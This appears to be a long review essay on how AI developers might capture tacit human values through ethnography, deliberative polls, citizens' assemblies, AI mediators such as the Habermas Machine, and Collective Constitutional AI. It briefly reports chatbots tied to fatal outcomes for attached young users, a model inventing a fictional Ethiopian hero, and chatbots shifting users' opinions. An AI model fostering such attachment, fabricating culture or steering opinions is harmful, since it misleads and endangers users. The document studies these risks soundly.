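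In the podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2025), Nelson gives the example of young people who became attached to chatbots, in some cases with fatal results. The chatbots had probably gone through some safety testing. Nelson thinks that turning to them for therapy and companionship was a very human thing to do, and that developers should have discussed this use with a wider range of people beforehand.

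Nelson's work in government shows what such a discussion might involve. Before publishing its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson's team consulted the public for about a year. It held online roundtables, published an email address, and set aside two hours every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. This was consultation rather than fieldwork, and Nelson says the resulting principles contained nothing new to AI policy. The process therefore isn't evidence that thick alignment finds tacit values, though it may have made the principles clearer and more legitimate.

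Schmer-Galunder also argues for thick alignment, and questions three assumptions in current research: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a good target to optimise. For example, courage means responding appropriately to danger, so taking more risks isn't always better. Similarly, people who receive a gift usually owe one in return, but giving it immediately makes the exchange look like a trade. A system that had learned only that people reciprocate gifts might do so too quickly and insult the giver.

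These are good reasons to distrust a simple score, although a more complicated score could include the right delay. Schmer-Galunder considers fieldwork impractical for AI and calls the paper "not a roadmap but a reorientation", so it offers no procedure that developers could test.

In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) call for models to give "thick outputs", answers that reflect the cultural meaning implied in a user's request. They argue that a model can be culturally aligned only in a particular interaction, so even 90% on a general test would not show much cultural depth. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 tests of cultural knowledge and objects that many treat culture as a set of fixed facts. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies thick models of value to institutions as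 well as AI.

These are all arguments, not reports of trials. Some work on African languages draws more directly on field research. CASTAC's *Automating Language, Losing Relationality* (2026), a post on an anthropology blog, describes a grandmother who pauses before answering a child. Her tone, her silence and their shared history are part of what she means, but none of them appears in a model's training text.

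*Decolonizing LLMs* (DeWitt Prat, Ndlovu Lucas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework based on earlier literature and the team's own research in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Researchers using it first examine their own assumptions and the history of the place, plan the work with African partners, and settle questions of consent and data. They then collect and analyse the data with local experts.

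The paper opens with an experiment that shows why local knowledge matters. A widely available model generated a story about Abba Otho, an Ethiopian folk hero who doesn't exist and whose heroism seemed rather Western. The framework is mainly a guide to studying how people use existing models, rather than to training new ones.

### Thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried a thicker way of judging AI with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote requests for pictures of their own cultures, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They judged the results alone, then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' comments into five kinds.

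| Kind of comment | What participants considered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks right | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Sri Lanka appears without beaches or railway stations |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to this group | A sari is in another region's style |
| Coherence | Whether people and things belong together | Women wear jewellery at a press club where women go to protest |
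| Connotation | What the picture implies | Every man in Pakistan has a beard |

Comparing a picture with photographs could show whether the tower is right, but the other judgments depend on knowing how people live. The comments on coherence are the most relevant to tacit values. One picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, and a participant objected that nobody ever does this. Few people would think to write that down or mention it in an interview. The faulty picture exposed the norm much as one of Garfinkel's breaches would, but without a real person breaking it. AI can produce such pictures cheaply, so researchers could use them to look for norms nobody has thought to ask about.

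Participants sometimes knew that a picture was wrong but could only say that "there's a vibe". They also disagreed at times. In Pakistan, some wanted pictures of women in Western clothes to show that the country is modern, while others thought traditional dress represented it better. The study developed a way of judging pictures, so it doesn't show whether using these judgments would improve a model.

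### One village, one observer

Fieldwork is expensive, and ethnographers usually study few people. Their defenders reply that ethnographers are looking for kinds of value, not counting how many people hold each one. One angry family is enough to show that politeness can offend, and researchers can then use a survey to find out how many families feel that way. That is fair, but it doesn't justify a book about "the Balinese" based mainly on one village.

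What researchers see also depends on who they are. Margaret Mead studied 68 girls on a Samoan island in 1925 and 1926, and concluded in *Coming of Age in Samoa* that they grew up with little stress and considerable sexual freedom. In 1983, after Mead's death, Derek Freeman attacked her account, drawing on his fieldwork on another island, mostly in the 1940s and 1960s. He described a strict society that prized virginity, and later claimed that Mead had believed a joke told by two young women.

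The anthropologist Paul Shankman later examined interviews with one of the women and concluded that they didn't support the story of a hoax. Mead and Freeman may have disagreed partly because she talked mainly to girls, while he attended meetings of chiefs, who had reason to uphold the official ideal. As in Malinowski's case, people can hold a strict public ideal and still tolerate private exceptions. But the two researchers worked on different islands, decades apart, so nobody can rerun the comparison under the same conditions.

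In *Writing Culture* (1986), a collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, anthropologists argued that ethnographers also shape their findings by how they write. They choose which voices to quote, and often present one person's interpretation as a whole people's view. One contributor, Vincent Crapanzano, complained that Geertz attributed elaborate feelings about cockfights to the Balinese without showing that any Balinese person had them.

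This criticism is a serious problem for using thick descriptions as evidence of values, because a brilliant interpretation may reflect its author more than the villagers. Anthropologists have responded by explaining their position more openly, quoting disagreements and writing with local people. These practices make an account easier to check, but they don't guarantee it is right.

Replacing outsiders with insiders solves only part of the problem. Qadri and colleagues' participants thought foreigners would misread pictures of their cultures, and one admitted to being biased about Africa. But insiders can overlook what they take for granted, and outsiders may notice it even though they understand the culture less well.

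Fieldwork also may not benefit the people it studies. Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropologists developed many of their concepts largely to serve colonial governments, which wanted to classify the people they ruled. People may have good reasons to hide things from a researcher, and a fieldworker who gains their trust could expose what they were protecting.

### Turning field notes into data

A developer cannot easily compare thousands of pages of field notes, so researchers usually *code* them, labelling passages according to a set of definitions. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models could identify features such as dancing, initiation or psychological discomfort in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures.

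On the main set of 115 features, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means finding every feature that was present and no others. The best models exceeded 0.60 for a ritual's purpose and for movements such as dancing. They stayed below 0.30 for features that require interpretation, such as discomfort, which are the features that make a description thick.

For most features, a single expert supplied the right answers, so a reasonable disagreement with that expert counted as a mistake. The models, which included DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also less capable than current ones. But the human results suggest that better models won't fully solve the problem. Two people separately coded six kinds of synchronised behaviour. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for general movement. If a description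 supports several readings, forcing it into one category discards the ambiguity, whether a person or a model does the coding.

Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel (2025), in *The AI Co-Ethnographer*, used a model to create the labels as well as apply them. They tested the system on a few interview transcripts, without field notes. When both the system and human coders used labels created by people, experts judged 66% of the system's choices relevant, compared with 77% of the human coders' choices. The experts rated the system's findings 3.29 out of 5 for insight on average, but they hardly agreed on which findings were insightful.

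Its labels mostly covered general themes, while the human coders sometimes added one for an individual's experience, such as "Biographical Context". General themes are easier to use, but they tend to leave out the personal history that explains what somebody meant.

### Can a language model write thick description?

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to produce thick descriptions on a large scale. They argue that institutions have relied on numbers because only people could write and interpret long descriptions, and that models have now removed that limit. As a first step, they suggest having a model design and apply a coding scheme for each new situation, while human experts check a sample.

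Kommers and colleagues have proposed this but not tried it. In their example, a coder still turns a paragraph about how people write when they are angry into a score from 0 to 3. They recognise that such a system could go on imposing one standard, only less visibly. They also warn that a government could use the same tools to search for disloyal thoughts.

In Ryle's wink example, if a report mentions only that a boy closed one eye, a language model can list the possible meanings, perhaps including some that Ryle didn't consider. But it can't tell which one is right. Neither could Geertz, because a thick description of a particular event requires evidence from that event, however much the writer knows about winking in general.

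A model can still describe what a custom usually means, because people have written about many customs. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested this with 296 questions from Igbo community sources in Nigeria, including what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into five parts.

Llama 3.3 70B chose the right answer from four options 99.0% of the time in English and 46.1% in Igbo. When models had to explain the answer in their own words, native speakers found that most lacked accurate and detailed cultural knowledge, even in English. The eight models tested included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models may do much better. Automated judges agreed with people about the quality of the language but not about whether the cultural content was right, which matters for Kommers and colleagues' plan.

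Giving a model somebody else's field notes would supply some of the missing evidence, but would leave it in much the same position as the anthropologists who relied on missionaries' reports. It could notice patterns that the fieldworker had missed, but couldn't observe anything the fieldworker had ignored. It also couldn't learn from someone complaining that it had punched too hard. It might fill the gaps with a plausible story, like the one about Abba Otho, and readers far from the village would have trouble telling that story from a real observation.

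Researchers could test whether fieldworkers learn more by being present than their notes record. They would take unpublished notes, which no model has been trained on, remove the fieldworker's interpretations, and give the first six months of notes to a model and to an anthropologist who has never visited the place. Both would explain what people there care about, then predict who would take offence during the next six months, and why. If both did as well as the fieldworker, being present would matter mainly for collecting the notes. If both did badly, the fieldworker must have learned things that are not in the notes.

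## Does group deliberation uncover values or create them?

An ethnographer may wait months for a disagreement that shows what people care about. Deliberation prompts one sooner, because organisers gather people who disagree and give them an issue and time to discuss it, then record what they think at the end. Someone who has never had to defend a value may have to put it into words. But people in groups also persuade one another and try to fit in, so the values they express after a weekend of discussion may be ones they didn't have before.

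### Polls and assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the *deliberative poll* in 1988. As the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains, researchers first survey a random sample of the public. They then invite members of the sample to a weekend of discussion and send them briefing materials with the arguments on each side. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and put questions from those groups to competing experts and politicians. Finally, they retake the original survey. Organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

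In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe an extra questionnaire on arrival for a poll on the future of Europe. It can help separate changes in participants' answers that happen at home from those that happen during the event. Newer polls often take place online, where software puts 5 to 12 people in a video room, keeps a queue of speakers and gives each of them up to 45 seconds.

A *citizens' assembly* also starts with random selection, but its members have to produce joint recommendations. They hear evidence, discuss it in small groups with facilitators, then draft proposals and vote on them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended legalising it, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues count over 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*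 (2026). AI developers have borrowed from these methods in projects such as Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's work on public input.

A deliberative poll is better evidence of what individuals think than an assembly's report is, because poll participants don't have to agree on anything and give their final answers privately. The report shows what most members could accept, usually with reasons, so it is better evidence of what they can justify to one another.

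### Discovery or construction?

Chwalisz and colleagues note that people often arrive at an assembly with strong feelings but no clear reasons for them. Discussion may supply the reasons. Suppose a tenant argues for rent control on the grounds that landlords are greedy, and a widow who lives on the rent from one flat replies that she has never raised it. The tenant may then realise that he minds the rent less than the fear of having to leave at short notice. Neither of them would have written this at home, because it took her reply to make him separate the two complaints.

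Something similar can happen in public consultations. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The existing system considered how long patients had been on the waiting list and how many years a transplant would add to their lives. People objected that this might penalise patients who had grown old because they had lived healthily. The final formula weighs ten factors, but it took 20 years to agree on.

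The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue instead that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. In experiments they reported in 1971, a typical pair of gambles offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 or an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Many people would rather play the first but put a higher price on the second. Of 173 students in one experiment, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price. If two ways of asking produce opposite answers, they can't both reveal a preference that people already had.

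Lichtenstein, Slovic and Robin Gregory later argued that researchers who ask people what something like a wetland is worth should act as architects, helping them build a defensible judgment, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. On this view, a weekend of deliberation is an elaborate way to elicit a judgment, and different briefings and discussions might produce a different one.

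Both views could be partly right. The tenant may have cared about security for years but had no opinion on a particular rent law until someone explained it. In that case, discussion would uncover the value and create the preference. If deliberation uncovers existing values, separate groups should tend to shift their views in the same direction, the changes should outlast the event, and a different but equally fair briefing should produce similar results.

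### How far do opinions move?

Opinions can move a long way in a weekend, as these results from the Deliberative Democracy Lab show.

| Poll | Opinion | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, 2007 | The Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods | 43% | 21% |
| Bulgaria, 2007 | Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone | 60% | 69% |
| UK, 2010 | Politicians and officials should fully disclose their contacts with lobbyists | 89% | 59% |
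| South Korea, 2011 | Humanitarian aid to North Korea should continue regardless of the nuclear issue | 43% | 78% |
| Poland, 2009 | The city should pay for the football stadium | 27% | 7% |

The Bulgarian participants became more likely to think that Roma neighbourhoods bred crime, but less likely to want the Roma to live apart. They may have cared about fairness or public safety all along and come to see segregation as part of the problem. They may also have learned which answer sounded decent. In the British case, nearly everyone supported disclosure at first, but a third of that support disappeared after people discussed it. This suggests that even values that seem too obvious to mention may change with discussion.

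The lab chose these examples itself, and it gives no figures for a control group of people who answered twice without deliberating. *America in One Room*, held in 2019, did have a control group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 500 registered voters discussed five national issues there over a long weekend. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of 49 proposals and moved closer on 22 of those 26, with statistically significant changes on 19. People's attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect others in the room.

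Not all of the changes lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, says that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run but eventually returned to their old views, although they were more active in civic life in the long run. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants still voted differently from the control group about a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement.

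Participants' return to their old opinions after the weekend shows that the new opinions were fragile, but not that the old ones were more genuine. A value that deliberation had uncovered should last after participants go home, but they went back to the same friends and news sources as before, and these may have shaped their old opinions as much as the weekend shaped the new ones.

### Opinion mixing

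Averages can't show whether everybody moved together or people changed places. Suppose four neighbours rate a plan at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If each adds two points, or each moves halfway towards the middle, they stay in the same order. If the most hostile neighbour jumps from 2 to 9 and the others stay put, the order changes. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call such reshuffling *opinion mixing*, and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

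τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) ÷ all pairs

If everyone keeps their place in the order, τ is 1. If people's second answers are unrelated to their first, τ is about 0. Four neighbours make six pairs, and the jump from 2 to 9 reverses three of them and leaves the other three unchanged, so τ is (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0. If everyone shifts in the same direction and the order stays the same, τ is still 1, though the shift might be mere conformity. Goyal and colleagues think a change in the order is more likely to mean that people have responded to arguments individually.

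The analysis covers two online deliberative polls run with Meta, one about bullying and safety in virtual spaces and one about AI chatbots. Control groups answered both surveys but received no briefing and took part in no discussion. Since τ depends only on how many pairs swap, the typical share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ) ÷ 2.

| | Virtual spaces, 2022 | AI chatbots, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
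| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ with deliberation | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ without deliberation | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped with deliberation | 38% | 34% |
| Pairs that swapped without deliberation | 35% | 31% |
| Questions with more mixing after deliberation | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |

The effect is very consistent but small. Deliberation reversed only two or three extra pairs in every hundred, and most of the reversals happened when researchers just asked people twice, without any discussion. If answers shift that much on their own, people can't have had very settled opinions for deliberation to uncover. Lichtenstein and Slovic would expect this, at least for unfamiliar matters such as automatic speech detection in a virtual room. People's views on caring for their parents are probably firmer.

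Some opinions were new. In the 2022 poll, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among people who deliberated, and from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. Deliberation also did not always push people toward agreement. Deliberators' answers spread further apart on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while control groups' answers nearly always moved slightly closer together.

Kendall's tau can't distinguish a change of mind from a careless answer, since both reverse the order of pairs in a ranking. Researchers could survey everyone a third time a few weeks later. If discussion helped people work out what they thought, their second and third answers should match more closely than the control group's.

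Goyal and colleagues also studied what changed people's minds at a 2021 event run with 38 US colleges, using language models to rate 6,232 spoken statements. Groups whose members spoke in favour of a proposal moved towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that discussion doesn't work mainly by raising considerations nobody had thought of, because the estimate for novelty is imprecise and the event had no control group.

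Another measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares people's reasons with their conclusions. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank some policies. The index is high when pairs of participants agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the considerations. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that the index typically rises in human assemblies. On three topics, agreement about policies rose by 0.104 and agreement about considerations by 0.077. Flechtner infers that people adjust their preferences to fit the considerations they share.

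That would support the middle view, in which people arrive with concerns and construct opinions from them. But the difference between the two figures is small, and Flechtner gives no margin of error for it. The considerations in the index also come from existing public debate, so it would miss any new ones raised during deliberation.

### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and moderators can handle only small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests an AI mediator that might overcome these limits. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

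About five people, who never talk to one another, each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system then runs a simulated election that counts every predicted ranking equally. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

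*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences among the candidate drafts instead of asking for them. People rank only four finalists. If a draft expressed something they cared about but the second model didn't predict that they would approve of it, they would probably never see it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, after being trained and promised a bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. However, the mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. In other groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first attempt about two thirds of the time.

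Participants' own views also converged. The gap between the shares for and against a proposal widened by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when other participants only read and rated each other's opinions. The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities averaged 29% of a divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

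In another trial, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions in separate groups. On five questions, groups tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

If deliberation uncovers something people share, separate groups should move the same way, as these did. But all of these groups used the same machine, so its bias could also explain the shift. Tessler and colleagues found no clear evidence that groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, although their estimate leaned slightly that way. They found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, which makes the machine's bias a less likely explanation.

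### Does a shared statement show a shared value?

In 66.6% of cases, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original words. In 60.3% of cases, they said that their view had not changed. They must therefore have said both in at least about 27% of cases. These people apparently felt that the machine had found better words for something they already thought, which is the kind of help people need with values that are hard to express.

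They could also have been wrong about that, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. Someone who adopts the group's wording might remember it as what they had thought all along. Researchers could check by asking people to apply their opinion to a new case before and after they see the statement. If the statement only improved the wording of their opinion, their decisions should stay the same.

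Even when people sincerely endorse the same statement, they may not share a value. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that opponents agreed on a list of human rights in the 1940s on condition that nobody asked them why. Neighbours might likewise agree that their street should be safe for children, though one wants fewer cars, another wants more police and a third wants the teenagers to go somewhere else. An AI system that had learned only the statement they agreed on would have little basis for deciding what to do about a proposed youth club.

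Tessler and colleagues recognised in 2024 that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair rather than because it matches their view. In their 2026 assessment, they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Common ground in this sense is a sensible goal for a mediator, and a statement of it can also record where a group disagrees. But approval then shows what a group can accept, which is weaker than a shared value.

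Flechtner considers the machine's results "underdetermined", because participants may have worked through their differences or just received wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after would help distinguish the two. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the philosopher Volpe, that a system that aims for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim for consensus.

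### What happens with larger groups or without people?

The 2026 assessment also suggests that a system that maximises approval might produce short, bland statements when used with thousands of participants rather than in small experiments. One remedy would be to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in two further stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But a concern held by only one person at each table could disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people shared it.

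The model that predicts rankings may also get them wrong for people who struggle to express themselves or write in non-standard English, whose values are often already missing from existing text. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and having the system ask questions when it is unsure. They warn that people might learn to misstate their opinions to steer the result. They also accept that people who write privately miss the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet, although they don't have to worry about how others will judge them.

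Live AI facilitation has not made people feel more heard so far. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. Participants' average rating of how heard they felt was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitator. Ratings were already high without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement.

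Simulated participants are a poor substitute for real ones. Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in 1,980 runs with 2025 models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents' views were initially roughly a third as varied as people's, and the agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When Flechtner gave agents profiles based on real participants' answers, they started further apart than people do, but their reasons and conclusions still didn't become more consistent. Agents that learned from the same written record have few unwritten concerns that would be new to one another.

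### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

Chatbots also change people's opinions, and it is hard to say when this is acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for judging this influence. People will not agree on which opinions a chatbot should encourage, but they might agree on a fair process for changing opinions. If a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as that process does, its influence is more likely to be benign.

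The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls in which people had deliberated. Most participants discussed one group of proposals with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter talked about travel instead. Discussing the proposals with a chatbot tended to move people's views in the same direction as deliberation had, while conversations about travel showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale after deliberation, did not clearly change after the chatbot conversations.

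The test assumes that people's views ought to change the way deliberation changed them. If deliberation creates preferences, a good score could mean only that the chatbot creates the same ones. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal thought, and that all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. And a chatbot could lose marks for giving someone better information than a poll did. They therefore advise against training models to score well. Another limitation is that 34 of the 65 proposals are about how chatbots should behave.

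The result is also relevant to tacit values, because the chatbots had learned mainly from text yet moved people in broadly the same direction as a meeting with other citizens. Much of what changes minds in a deliberative poll may therefore be arguments that people have already written down. The narrower partisan gap is more likely to require other people, which would fit with participants softening their views as they heard how policies affected one another.

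### Who shapes the discussion?

Confident, educated speakers tend to have more influence in a group, and the political theorist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favours those who already know how to sound reasonable. Fishkin responds by using trained moderators and random groups, and by counting everyone's private questionnaire equally. These measures help, but they can't make people speak. Even with a queue and a time limit, an average of 28.4% of participants in the college event said nothing about a given proposal, so the group never heard their reasons, although their votes still counted.

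Some organisers try to prevent this by having people think alone first. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a Japanese tool called Cartographer, which assembly members use to record what they think and what they don't yet understand. The people at each table then look at everyone's responses before anyone speaks.

Speaking in public also encourages people to give respectable reasons. Someone who opposes a hostel because they dislike its residents will probably give parking as the reason. The political theorist Jon Elster thought such hypocrisy could have a civilising effect, since people who keep appealing to the common good may start to act on it. That may be good for politics, but the reasons people give in the transcript are a poor record of what they cared about beforehand. Private questionnaires reduce the problem but don't remove it, because people may want their answers to match what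 they said aloud.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that deliberation can also make groups of like-minded people more extreme. Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll differs in the relevant ways because it uses mixed groups, moderators and balanced materials. He and three colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become uniform, more extreme, or closer to the views of their more advantaged members. Research on other kinds of deliberation is less reassuring. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, which split about evenly between finding more polarization and finding less.

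Fishkin's reply about the briefings is less complete. Organisers publish them, and usually have people from opposing sides check them for balance. But a balanced briefing can still leave out a concern that neither side has noticed. The agenda can leave out concerns too. In the 2022 poll with Meta, all 11 agenda items were about how to run virtual spaces, such as whether moderators should be visible, and none was about whether people wanted such spaces in their lives. Organisers could test how much their choices matter by having two teams prepare separate briefings on the same issue and giving each group one of the two at random.

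### Which missing values can a group bring out?

Deliberation is good at bringing out values that seem too obvious to mention, provided someone in the group doesn't share them. A parent has no reason to tell other parents that children need somewhere to run about, but might have to say so to a group that includes a developer and a retired couple. If everyone takes the same thing for granted, it may never come up.

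A discussion can also reveal a value that people hadn't noticed, much as a broken rule does in ethnography. The tenant learned something about himself because the widow's situation didn't fit his argument. Such disagreement is less artificial than a staged breach, and participants can question each other on the spot, but it is limited to the issue on the agenda. Facilitators, like interviewers, could ask anyone whose view changed to recall an earlier time when the same concern mattered. If the tenant remembered turning down a cheaper flat because the lease was short, his concern probably came before the discussion.

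Deliberation is weakest on values that are hard to put into words, because people who can give reasons have an advantage. A nurse who can tell when a patient wants a hand on the arm may lose an argument to a manager with a clear policy on physical contact. As in the jam experiment, people may settle on whatever reason is easiest to say, and the group may add pressure to defend it. Stories and demonstrations would help more than arguments. An AI mediator can suggest wording, but it can only work from what participants write.

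Random selection brings in people who would never volunteer an opinion online, which is an advantage over found text. It helps much less with people who are afraid to speak. A worker may keep quiet in front of a supervisor, and a woman in front of her husband's relatives. Private written contributions, like those in the Habermas Machine, could let them take part without revealing who they are, as long as they trust whoever runs the system.

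## Can the material change a model without losing what made it valuable?

Suppose the worker who kept quiet in front of her supervisor later writes down in private what matters to her. Developers seldom train a model directly on an account like hers, or on interviews, recordings or field notes. They usually convert this material into summaries, rules or labels, which are easier to compare and combine. Each conversion drops something, and what remains tends to be easy to say and widely shared. Found text has the same bias, so a developer could pay for months of fieldwork and end up with rules that were already on the web.

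### From an event to a training signal

Suppose a researcher films the nurse who can tell when a frightened patient wants a hand on the arm. She touches a man's arm, feels him stiffen, takes her hand away after two seconds and moves her chair a little closer instead.

| Stage | What it contains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The touch, the stiffening, the withdrawn hand, the chair | – |
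| Recording | Pictures and sound, including the two seconds | What she felt under her hand, and how he had behaved that morning |
| Transcript | "Nurse touches patient's arm and says she will stay" | The timing, the withdrawn hand and the chair |
| Label | "Comforting touch" | Any sign that he didn't want it |
| Training signal | Answers that recommend touch score higher | The nurse, the man and the reason |

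The example is invented, and a careful transcriber would do better, but it shows that conversion can reverse a lesson as well as blur it, because people working on one stage usually see only what the previous stage produced. A developer who has kept the video can repair some of the damage by labeling the footage again, but can't recover sensations the camera didn't record.

Words can also add information. If the researcher asks the nurse afterwards, she may say that she moved because he stiffened, which a viewer could easily miss. A developer would learn more about her value from a field note that included her answer than from the video. The trouble is mostly with very short descriptions written for another purpose, such as the picture captions in Kamath and colleagues' experiment.

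### Ways into a model

Developers can use the material in at least five ways, which lose different things.

| Route | What the developer does | What it can keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Trains the model to favour answers that fit a list of rules | A statement that people can read and dispute | Reasons, exceptions and priorities tend to drop out |
| Preference labels | Trains on which answers people liked better | Judgments that people can't explain | No record of why they chose |
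| Retrieved examples | Stores cases and shows the model the most similar ones when it answers | The details of particular cases | The software has to find the right case, and someone has to have described it well |
| Direct training on video or audio | Trains on the recordings themselves | Timing, distance and tone of voice | Recordings show what people did, not whether they approved |
| Testing only | Uses the material to judge a finished model | Potentially all of it | The model stays as it was |

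With retrieval, a developer can correct or delete a stored case without retraining the model. Retrieval improved GPT-4o's score on EgoNormia, although the model received the examples as short sentences. Training directly on recordings would preserve details such as the two seconds and the chair, but someone would still have to judge the footage. Most published experiments use principles or preference labels.

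### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Constitutional AI is an Anthropic training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and developers train on those judgments. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the public wrote the principles together. The researchers believe theirs was the first language model trained on principles written this way.

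The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

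Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement scores 0.57 if 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with it, and 0.74 if 86% of both agree. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. The researchers chose this cutoff because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

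Multiplying the shares stops a large group from imposing its rules on a smaller one, but it also removes nearly everything that only a minority cares about. Participants voted without discussing the statements, so a value that people recognise only after someone explains it had little chance of being selected.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was faked, the one trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence, while the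 other refused to answer.

The model's abilities hardly changed. The two models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless.

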